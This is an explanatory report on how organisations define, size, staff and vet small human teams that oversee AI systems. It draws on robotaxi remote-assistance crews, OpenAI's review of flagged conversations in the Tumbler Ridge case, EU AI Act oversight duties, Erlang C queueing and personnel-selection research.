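# Building and keeping a small, trusted team of people to oversee an AI system in operation

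## What an oversight team is and where such teams work today

An oversight team is a group of people, called overseers, whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system in operation and to intervene when it errs. A hospital may give the job to its radiologists, a driverless-taxi company to operators who answer requests from the cars, and an AI laboratory to reviewers who read suspicious conversations. Many of these teams are small, and their members have unusual access. They may see private data, overrule the system or take it out of service. The organisation therefore has to trust them, and it has to make sure that trust stays justified as they tire, change jobs and grow used to a system that is nearly always right.

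### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. Oversight works if harms become rarer or less severe. "Deliberate" means that someone has appointed the overseers, trained them and given them a place in the organisation, so a clinician who happens to notice an error is not overseeing the system in this sense. Overseers monitor the system by checking its behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. When they find a problem, they intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, retraining the system, or escalating the case to someone with more authority or expertise.

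Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an AI tool on head CT scans. The tool marks suspected bleeding on the image, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves suspected cases up the queue. It can miss a bleed or flag one that is not there, and either mistake can hurt the patient. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. The radiologist has to have the cues (the image, the patient's history, the tool's confidence score), notice them and read them correctly. A badly calibrated confidence score can cause the radiologist to misread the cues even after looking at all of them. Intervention then requires a person with the authority and skill to act, and an action that can still be taken in time.

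The framework separates at least three layers of oversight, which differ in what they look at and what they can change.

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs. The reporting radiologist compares the tool's flag with the image and overrides a wrong one before it does harm.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns. Senior radiologists and clinical safety staff look at alert rates, clusters of overrides and shifts after a software update, perhaps weekly or monthly. They can restrict the tool to certain patients, suspend it or order retraining.
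- *Compliance oversight* enforces law and contract. Compliance officers and regulators can demand changes or withdraw the tool's certification. The general definition has this layer monitoring in real time, but in the hospital example it runs on periodic audits and incident notices.

A radiologist who overrides one wrong flag cannot tell from that case whether the tool fails on every scan from a particular machine. The safety staff can find that out from the monthly figures, but too late for that patient. So radiologists have to report odd patterns to the safety staff, who have to tell them what to look out for.

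Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), on whose work the framework builds, define oversight more narrowly in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They write that an overseer may also monitor system performance, but that this task is not part of oversight. The wider definition seems safer for anyone building a team. A slow rise in the tool's error rate harms patients whether or not looking for it counts as oversight, and the narrow definition makes it easier to leave that job unassigned.

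### Four conditions of effective oversight

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues adopt an account of responsibility under which a person who has the first three is morally responsible for an outcome. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much a given setting needs.

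Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the risk. Overseers lack it if their override button does nothing, or if they sit on a committee that nobody has to listen to. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes the case of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An organisation gives a team causal power when it sets the team's duties and authority. Authority may also change how overseers see their own role. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the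 crash, than participants who had one.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to tell when a risk is near and which action would avert it. The radiologist needs to know neuroanatomy and that the tool does worse on scans blurred by movement or taken after surgery. Training and certification help most directly with this. Certification is formal permission to handle a given kind of case, earned by passing a test. Selection helps too, because a short course can't teach someone to read a brain scan.

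An overseer has self-control if they can decide on an action and carry it through. Drugs, lack of sleep and boredom can all take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine the job of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling that person to concentrate harder will do little, so the remedy is to set suitable shift lengths, breaks and workloads, and to check regularly whether overseers still catch errors.

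The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other legitimate interests. Malice violates this condition, and a conflict of roles can too. In the hospital example, the radiologist uses the tool to get through a queue under turnaround targets but is also supposed to catch its mistakes. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold both roles. Sterz and colleagues list the combination as a hazard, citing a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness in the shortlist. Vetting (checks on a person's record, fitness and trustworthiness, before and after hiring), trust within the team and reasons to stay in it all support this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but acknowledges that interface designers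 may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions. Vetting and outside auditors are needed where interface design fails to stop them.

The tasks and conditions do not correspond one-to-one. Sterz and colleagues think that training can in principle serve all four conditions. Accountability can sharpen attention by requiring overseers to explain themselves, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand. Sterz and colleagues derive these effects from theory and earlier psychological research, and did not test them on a working oversight team.

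### Remote assistance crews

In remote assistance, a person at a distance advises a driverless vehicle when it requests help, while the vehicle keeps control. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the work at Aurora, a maker of driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. When a truck meets an unusual road closure, it sends a request, and a specialist replies with information or a suggestion. The truck follows a suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

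Assistants see more or less what the vehicle's sensors pick up. Assistants at Zoox, a robotaxi company, also see the vehicle's planned actions. Motional's assistants get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but can't see or hear inside the cabin.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. Software assigns each request to a free agent certified to handle it, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, contact with the police and towing. Waymo's letter to the Senate adds that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

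Gaube and colleagues distinguish between handover, where a person takes over when the system reaches the limit of its competence, and error detection, where a person notices that the system has gone wrong. Remote assistance resembles handover, except that the vehicle stays in control. It offers little error detection, because the vehicle's own software triggers the request, and a vehicle that misreads a scene with full confidence will not send one. The EDPS says that much oversight rests on flawed assumptions, including the belief that automated systems will hand unusual cases to humans. The people in the systemic layer, who review logs and incidents afterwards, therefore have to find these confident errors.

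A crew can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo's letter describes a system designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but that design did not prevent this violation.

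The job itself is part of the difficulty. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the 2025 research seminar behind the Gaube framework, discusses a fleet run this way. The overseer has to work out what is happening on a distant street from limited information, often after breaking off another task, and the workload fluctuates. The report recommends that the overseer receive the location, the reason for the request and some possible actions before having to decide anything.

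### Reviewers at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have a different kind of team, which reads conversations and reviews accounts that automated filters have flagged because they seem to break the laboratory's rules. The reviewers decide whether to take no action, act against the account or escalate the case. OpenAI has a small team of this sort. Much less is public about these reviewers than about remote assistants.

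These reviewers mostly read what has already happened, whereas a remote assistant replies to a vehicle that is waiting in the road. They also have more power over the user than over the model, which other staff would have to retrain. They depend on the filter to select cases for them. Sterz and colleagues think such preselection may help, since an overseer with fewer cases can understand each one better, but misuse that the filter misses never reaches a reviewer. Langer and colleagues mention a more demanding arrangement for AI used in psychotherapy, in which staff in a control room could oversee conversations with patients and step in.

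### The Senate inquiry of 2026

Most of what the public knows about remote assistance crews comes from one inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven driverless-vehicle companies, whose replies are dated from 17 February to 26 March. Among other things, he asked how often remote assistance sessions occur and how often they change the vehicle's plan. Markey's office reports that every company refused to say. The companies avoided the question in different ways.

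| Company | What its remote assistants can do | Answer on how often they step in |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice; cannot drive the truck | Frequency "varies"; no figure |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | Confidential; figures "could be misleading" |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No rate, only a change in the mix of cases |
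| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No figure; cites security, privacy and confidentiality |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance, unlock doors; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | No reply to this question |
| Waymo | Answer queries and suggest paths; a specialist could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, a function never used outside training | Trade secret; says requests per mile have fallen |
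| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | No figure |

Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 agents are enough for 3,000 cars, or work out what share of their advice is wrong.

One senator's office ran the inquiry, not a Senate committee, and used its report to argue for federal action. The letters are the companies' own accounts. Lawyers or policy and government-relations staff signed six of the seven, and only Waymo reports an outside audit of its crew. The letters can also be selective. May Mobility's letter gives a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds between vehicle and assistant, and the company gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds when the senator's staff followed up. Such letters are decent evidence that a company has a rule, but weak evidence that people follow it or that it works. Unflattering admissions deserve more weight, such as Tesla's account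 of remote driving or Waymo's statement that about half its agents work in the Philippines.

### How far evidence from other fields transfers

None of this work follows a whole AI oversight team over several years. Langer and colleagues list long-term evaluation among the field's needs. For now, much of the evidence on how to choose, train and keep overseers has to come from aviation, nuclear work, security and medicine.

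Those fields' findings about people should carry over fairly well. One group at the seminar described the human problems of AI oversight as "old human factors wine in a new bottle." Tiredness, wandering attention and reluctance to contradict a colleague do not depend much on the kind of machine being overseen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is an old finding that has already reappeared with AI. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped significantly, and experienced radiologists were also affected.

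Findings that depend on a stable, well-understood machine are harder to apply to AI oversight. Gaube and colleagues point out that AI systems are opaque and probabilistic, that their performance can drift, and that some faults show up only in aggregate. The overseer's job also changes as the system does. Motional reports in its letter that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. A course based on the 2022 cases would have prepared assistants for a problem that is now a small share of their work. A retraining interval or staffing ratio from a nuclear control room is therefore a first guess, which the team has to check against its own errors.

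Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails in place before deployment. More evidence about what makes a good oversight team would not solve this problem.

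## Setting the team's duties, authority and size

An organisation can't say how many overseers it needs until it has decided what they will do. It has to settle which cases reach a person, what that person may do alone, when a second person must agree or take over, and who may stop the system. The answers affect the headcount. For example, if two overseers must agree before a serious step, one person working a night shift alone can't take that step.

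### From the first alert to the stop button

Cases reach overseers by several routes. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the company's cars send requests when they meet ambiguous scenes, sometimes even when they could confidently proceed. A Tesla rider can ask for help over an audio link. At OpenAI, automated filters pick out conversations for review. The threshold for requests and flags largely determines the team's workload. If a car sends a request for every parked lorry, its crew will have too many to handle, but if it hardly ever sends one, it will make mistakes that the crew never sees. Whoever runs the team should therefore have a say in setting the threshold, even if engineers regard it as a software setting.

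The team should have at least one way to find errors that doesn't depend on the system requesting help, because the system sends no request when it makes an error with high confidence. Tesla's team leads audit a random selection of help requests, which can catch an operator's wrong action but not these errors. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary trips would help to catch them.

An overseer can reasonably act alone where a wrong action does little harm or is easy to undo. Waymo's software limits each agent to the functions that agent is certified to use, and agents have no access to the system that enforces this rule. General agents therefore handle only the simpler requests. At Tesla, internal software assigns each connection to a car, so operators can't connect whenever they like.

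Waymo sends harder cases, such as collisions, to its Event Response Team, which consists of its most senior assistants. This keeps long, delicate cases from tying up agents who could be answering short requests. It also creates a smaller team with its own shifts to fill. If the only person certified for collisions on a night shift is ill, general agents can't cover for them, however many are on duty.

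The two companies differ most in how much control they give staff over a car as a last resort. Before a Tesla operator can drive a car directly, every other option must have failed, the car must be moving at 2 mph or less, and its software must grant access. Tesla argues in its letter that this saves time, because a badly placed car would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee. Waymo allows much less control. Its 2 mph function, so far used only in training, lets a specially trained member of the Event Response Team prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles.

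Tesla's arrangement lets operators rescue a car from more situations, but the car's safety then depends partly on the operator's attention and the quality of the connection. Tesla does not describe requiring a second person's approval before an operator starts to drive. If takeovers are as rare as Tesla says, a team lead could confirm each one with a delay of a few seconds.

Stopping a single vehicle usually takes no human authority, because the software pulls over when it loses contact. It is harder to find out who may suspend a whole service. Markey asked the companies for their internal rules on escalation and intervention, and Waymo and May Mobility withheld theirs as confidential. Zoox gives a partial answer by saying that it tracks how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

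A sensible default is to let any overseer on duty stop the system, but to require a senior person or two people together to restart it, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a late one. This default fails where stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, so the designers of a stop function have to choose a safe state for the system to end up in.

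### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of these choices will become legal duties. The AI Act splits them between a system's provider, who develops it, and its deployer, who uses it. The Act's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

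Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, these provisions cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well, but do less for self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who knows about automation bias, for example, can still fall for it. Neither provision limits shift lengths, sets a minimum team size, or caps the miss rate (the share of real errors that overseers fail to catch), so a deployer that wants such limits has to work them out itself.

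Article 14(5) sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second person who already knows the first one's conclusion may simply go along with it. EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so a police force may well want to keep the check voluntarily.

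None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Robotaxi crews that serve American streets fall outside the Act, so for them Article 14 is at most a useful checklist.

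### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's handling of one ChatGPT account shows how much can depend on the rule for escalation. Over several days in June 2025, a user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

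Some of the staff had wanted to go further. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and other outlets report its account differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and management decided against it. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) says the group itself made the decision. If Fortune's version is right, the reviewers' concern may never have reached anyone with more authority.

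OpenAI described its procedure publicly two months after the ban, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A "small team" trained on the usage policies reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement".

On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban and the lack of a referral less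 than two weeks after the killings, and Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting.

In a letter after that meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and outside experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its filters.

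Outsiders could check little of this. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told BetaKit that he had not yet seen a detailed plan (*Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). A week later he asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

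In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town, and the company published a fuller description of its procedure. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. For cases where the risk to others is imminent and credible, OpenAI now writes "we notify law enforcement", where it previously wrote that it "may" do so.

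The dispute over who made the original decision is now in court. Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this. He says the head of global affairs had no part in the decision, public relations played no role, and the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon.

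Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over the failure to notify the authorities. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with only narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Readers should then be able to compare what the reviewers saw with the threshold they applied, though the conversations alone won't show who overruled whom, if anyone did.

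The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Many people write about violence and never commit any, and a lower threshold sends more of their private conversations to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is a good one without knowing how many conversations were reviewed, how many referrals were made earlier and how many turned out to be warranted. Nobody knows whether a call in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

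Still, the escalation rule had weaknesses that OpenAI could have seen at the time. It required evidence of imminent planning, which a conversation may not contain even when the danger is real. When a dozen people who know the policies can't agree on a case, their disagreement is a reason to bring in someone with expertise they lack, such as a specialist in threat assessment, within a fixed number of hours. The rule should also name who makes the final decision, and that person should record their reasons whenever they reject the reviewers' recommendation. OpenAI and the plaintiffs are now arguing over facts that such a record would help to settle. Finally, someone has to stay responsible for the case after a ban. Closing the account removed the user from the service but didn't address any danger she posed, and it may have made her harder to watch.

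### Blame without power

Critics doubt that putting people in charge of oversight achieves much. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator is blamed when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, confusing signals from the machinery contributed to the operators' mistakes.

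In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

Remote assistants could easily end up in this position. They have only seconds to judge a street they see through cameras, and their names are in the log. Reviewers at an AI laboratory may face it too, if the company makes them responsible for spotting dangerous users but gives someone else the power to act.

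The objection is right about oversight that exists only on paper. Green's own remedy is to require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show why the algorithm is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to let the public review both. A company can apply the same test to its team by writing down, beside every duty, the authority, information and time the overseer has for it. If one is missing, the company should supply it or move the duty to a manager who has it. If no person could do the job in the time available, adding an overseer won't make the system safe, and the company has to change the system or keep it out of use.

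Green's evidence also concerns officials who receive an algorithm's recommendation and may depart from it. A remote assistant has the easier task of answering a specific question from the vehicle. Green's conclusion therefore applies more strongly to overseers who are supposed to notice errors unprompted than to remote assistants.

### Too much power in a few hands

The team can also be too powerful. O'Leary says hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. A few people with full control over a system of that size could read private conversations, cut off users they dislike, or change how the system treats a political subject. Members of a robotaxi crew with unrestricted access could strand cars across a city. They might do so out of malice, or because someone had bribed or threatened them.

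Vetting reduces this danger, but an organisation can first reduce it by giving team members less power. Permissions like Waymo's keep an agent from reaching functions outside the job. The car can also refuse unsafe advice, which limits the damage a hostile or careless agent can do. An organisation can require two people to approve any action that affects many users at once, and a log that the team can't edit makes misuse easier to trace. People affected by the team's decisions need some recourse too. OpenAI, for instance, lets users appeal against a ban.

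These controls don't prevent two overseers from colluding, or executives from rewriting the permissions or overruling the team. The plaintiffs in the OpenAI lawsuits complain about the power held by people above the investigators. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. He favours a legal duty to report violent threats. Such a duty would leave the company less discretion, but it would probably also produce more reports about harmless people. Outside evaluators are another partial remedy.

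An organisation can address the complaints about both blame and power by separating the power to stop the system from the power to steer it. Overseers need broad power to stop the system or reject its output, because otherwise they would be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent. They seldom need broad power to redirect the system or change its rules, which is the power most open to abuse. Overseers can also abuse the power to stop the system, so the organisation should review every stop afterwards and be able to restart quickly when there was no good reason for it.

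### How many people it takes to fill one seat

The size of the team depends first on how many workstations, or seats, must be staffed and during which hours. Aurora runs its trucks day and night. Interiano describes 12-hour shifts that alternate between four days on with three off, and three days on with four off. A specialist therefore works seven shifts every two weeks, an average of 42 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 ÷ 42 = 4 people.

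That assumes nobody is ever ill, on holiday or in training. If people are absent for 15% of their rostered time, each seat needs 4 ÷ 0.85, or about 4.7 people. Two seats need 9.4, so the smallest team that can apply a two-person rule at any hour is about 10 people. Even then, both overseers are busy whenever they confer.

Breaks further increase the number of people needed. Aurora's specialists have to leave their workstations during a break, which helps them stay alert but leaves the seat empty unless someone covers it. If breaks took up 90 minutes of each shift (an assumed figure, since Aurora doesn't give one), a seat in constant use would need 4.6 people before allowing for absence and 5.4 after.

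Other shift patterns give similar results. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work in a shift. If each works five shifts a week, keeping one seat filled at all times takes about 4.5 people, or 5.3 with 15% absence. At May Mobility, where the active time is 6 hours and 55 minutes, it would take 4.9 people, or 5.7 with absence. May Mobility needs fewer because its assistants work only between 7:45 a.m. and 6 p.m. Limiting the hours of service is the simplest way to keep a team small. On Aurora's pattern, a seat filled for 12 hours a day takes only 2 people, or 2.4 with absence.

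### What Waymo's ratios leave out

It is harder to work out how many people must be on duty when the team answers requests. Waymo has 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo says the fleet provides about 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 agent-hours a week, which works out to about 34 rides per agent-hour. If each agent is scheduled for 40 to 45 hours a week and is absent for 15% of them, the company would need between 300 and 350 agents in total to keep 70 on duty.

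Neither ratio measures the agents' workload, so the published figures can't show whether the crew is comfortable or overwhelmed. Some of the 3,000 vehicles are charging or parked, and the 70 agents include the Event Response Team, which does different work. Most importantly, the workload depends on the number of requests agents handle, which Waymo keeps secret. If each ride produced one request that took 30 seconds to handle, 34 rides an hour would give an agent 17 minutes of work, leaving the agent idle most of the time. If each request took two minutes, the same rides would create 68 minutes of work every hour, and the agent could never keep up.

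A crew large enough for the average hour of the week will also be too small at peak times, such as a Saturday night. Waymo says it plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, as any operator should.

### Waiting times

Even when the crew can handle the total work, some requests have to wait because they arrive irregularly. The standard tool for estimating how many is the Erlang C formula, from the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges. Its inputs are the number of agents, *c*, and the load, *a*, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average handling time in hours. The load equals the average number of agents who would be busy if no request had to wait.

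The share of requests that find every agent busy is

W ÷ (S + W)

where

- W = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)
- S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … , continued up to the term with the power c − 1

The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. S represents the situations where at least one agent is free, and W represents those where all are busy.

If 60 requests arrive each hour and each lasts two minutes, the load is 60 × 2/60 = 2. For three agents, S is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and W is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ 1 = 4. The share of requests that wait is 4 ÷ 9, or about 44%. The same calculation for larger teams gives the following results.

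| Agents on duty | Share of time each agent is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 53 seconds | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 10 seconds | 6% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 2 seconds | 1% |

If there is enough work to keep two agents busy for the whole shift, a team of two will face a queue that grows without limit, because they can never make up the time they lose in quiet spells. With five agents hardly anyone waits, but each agent is idle for 60% of the shift. A manager who sees only the idle time will be tempted to cut a seat, especially since five seats take 24 people and three take 15 on Aurora's shift pattern with 15% absence.

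Small crews are also fragile. With three agents on duty, if the average request takes two and a half minutes instead of two, the share that waits rises from 44% to 70%. Large crews need proportionally less spare capacity. At 600 requests an hour, ten times as many, 28 agents are enough to keep the share that waits at about 6%, while ten separate crews of five would need 50 agents. An organisation that splits its overseers by city or by type of case loses some of this advantage, so the split should bring benefits that justify the extra staff.

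The formula assumes that requests are independent and arrive at a constant average rate, that handling times vary in a particular random way, and that every request stays in the queue until an agent takes it. An oversight team should check whether these assumptions hold. Waymo's cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, so its queue should be shorter than the formula predicts. Clustered requests make a queue longer than predicted. If a power cut knocks out a district's traffic lights, many cars may send the same request within minutes, and a calculation from the hourly average won't show the resulting queue. Teams can replay a bad day from their logs to see what would have happened with one agent more or fewer.

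How long a request can wait depends on what the system does in the meantime. A truck that has pulled off the freeway can wait some minutes, but the team should move a request from a car that is blocking an ambulance to the front of the queue. Reviewers of flagged conversations may have hours to respond, but someone needs to be on duty at night to handle warnings of an imminent attack.

### What a small team gains and loses

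A small team has advantages where the work is sensitive. Fewer people see private conversations or learn the system's weak points, and there are fewer to vet and fewer to suspect after a leak. Members who regularly work together also learn how their colleagues judge cases and can tell when one of them is having a bad day. But a team can be small and still lack this familiarity, because four people who take turns in one seat meet only at the change of shift. Waymo's typical shifts run from 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am, and the hour of overlap gives people time to hand over open cases and discuss them.

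Secrecy also keeps outsiders from challenging bad decisions. OpenAI's choice not to call the police stayed inside the company for eight months, until the press reported it after the killings. A team can keep its cases confidential and still publish its rules and the number of cases at each stage. Had OpenAI done so, outsiders could have questioned its threshold for police referrals sooner.

The main disadvantage of a small team is its lack of reserves. When one agent in a crew of four is sick, the share of requests that wait rises from 17% to 44%, and a resignation has the same effect for months while a replacement trains. Larger operators have backup that a team of ten in one room does not. Waymo automatically moves work to another centre if one fails, and Zoox can shift sessions between centres or call in more assistants.

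It can gain some of that resilience by certifying people who have other jobs in the organisation. Aurora has cross-trained existing employees, including former vehicle operators, as remote assistance specialists. Such a reserve could handle simple requests during a surge while the core team keeps the serious cases and the power to stop the system. Each reservist adds another person with access, but narrow permissions limit what that person can see or do. The organisation should also have a rule for reducing the system's use if even the reserve is overstretched, as Zoox does with its robotaxis. The overseer on duty should be able to apply that rule without asking the people whose revenue it will cut.

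## Choosing and vetting the members

An organisation hiring an overseer has to decide whether the person can do the work and whether it can trust them with the access, and each decision needs different evidence. When hiring someone to check an AI's brain scan results, for example, it needs to test whether they can spot wrongly flagged scans and separately look for signs, such as a criminal record, that they might sell patients' data. An employer who relies on a single overall impression of a candidate may let charm or skill make up for a worrying record.

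### How researchers test a selection method

A selection method is valid to the extent that people who score well on it later do the job well. Researchers usually express this as a correlation, from 0 if scores don't predict performance to 1 if they predict it perfectly. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires some of them and later compares their scores with their performance. A concurrent study is quicker because the employer tests people who already do the job.

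The raw correlation is usually too low, for two reasons. First, performance is usually measured by a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, a raw correlation of 0.31 becomes 0.31 ÷ √0.60, or 0.40. Second, an employer who hires only high scorers never finds out how the low scorers would have done. The narrower range of scores weakens the correlation, and researchers can correct for this range restriction too.

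In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier reviews had often overcorrected for range restriction. The reviewers estimated the restriction from predictive studies, where it can be large, and applied the same correction to every study, although about 80% of the studies were concurrent and needed little or no correction. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the new estimates with those Schmidt and Hunter had published in 1998.

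| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | One setting in ten falls below | Gap between White and Black candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive test | .51 | .31 (since lowered to .23) | .13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 | 0.10 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 0.32 |
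| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 | 0.49 |

The last column gives the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations.

Even the best of these methods predicts job performance only modestly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of .42 means that a candidate in the top half on the interview has a 64% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 50% for a candidate picked at random. The chance is 57% for a cognitive test, which has a validity of .23, and 52% for years of experience.

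Critics of the revision think it goes too far in the other direction, because it doesn't correct for range restriction in studies where its effect is unknown. Sackett and colleagues defend this as the cautious choice. The dispute is mostly about how much weight cognitive tests deserve. It gives employers no reason to go back to unstructured interviews, which do worse than structured ones in both sets of estimates.

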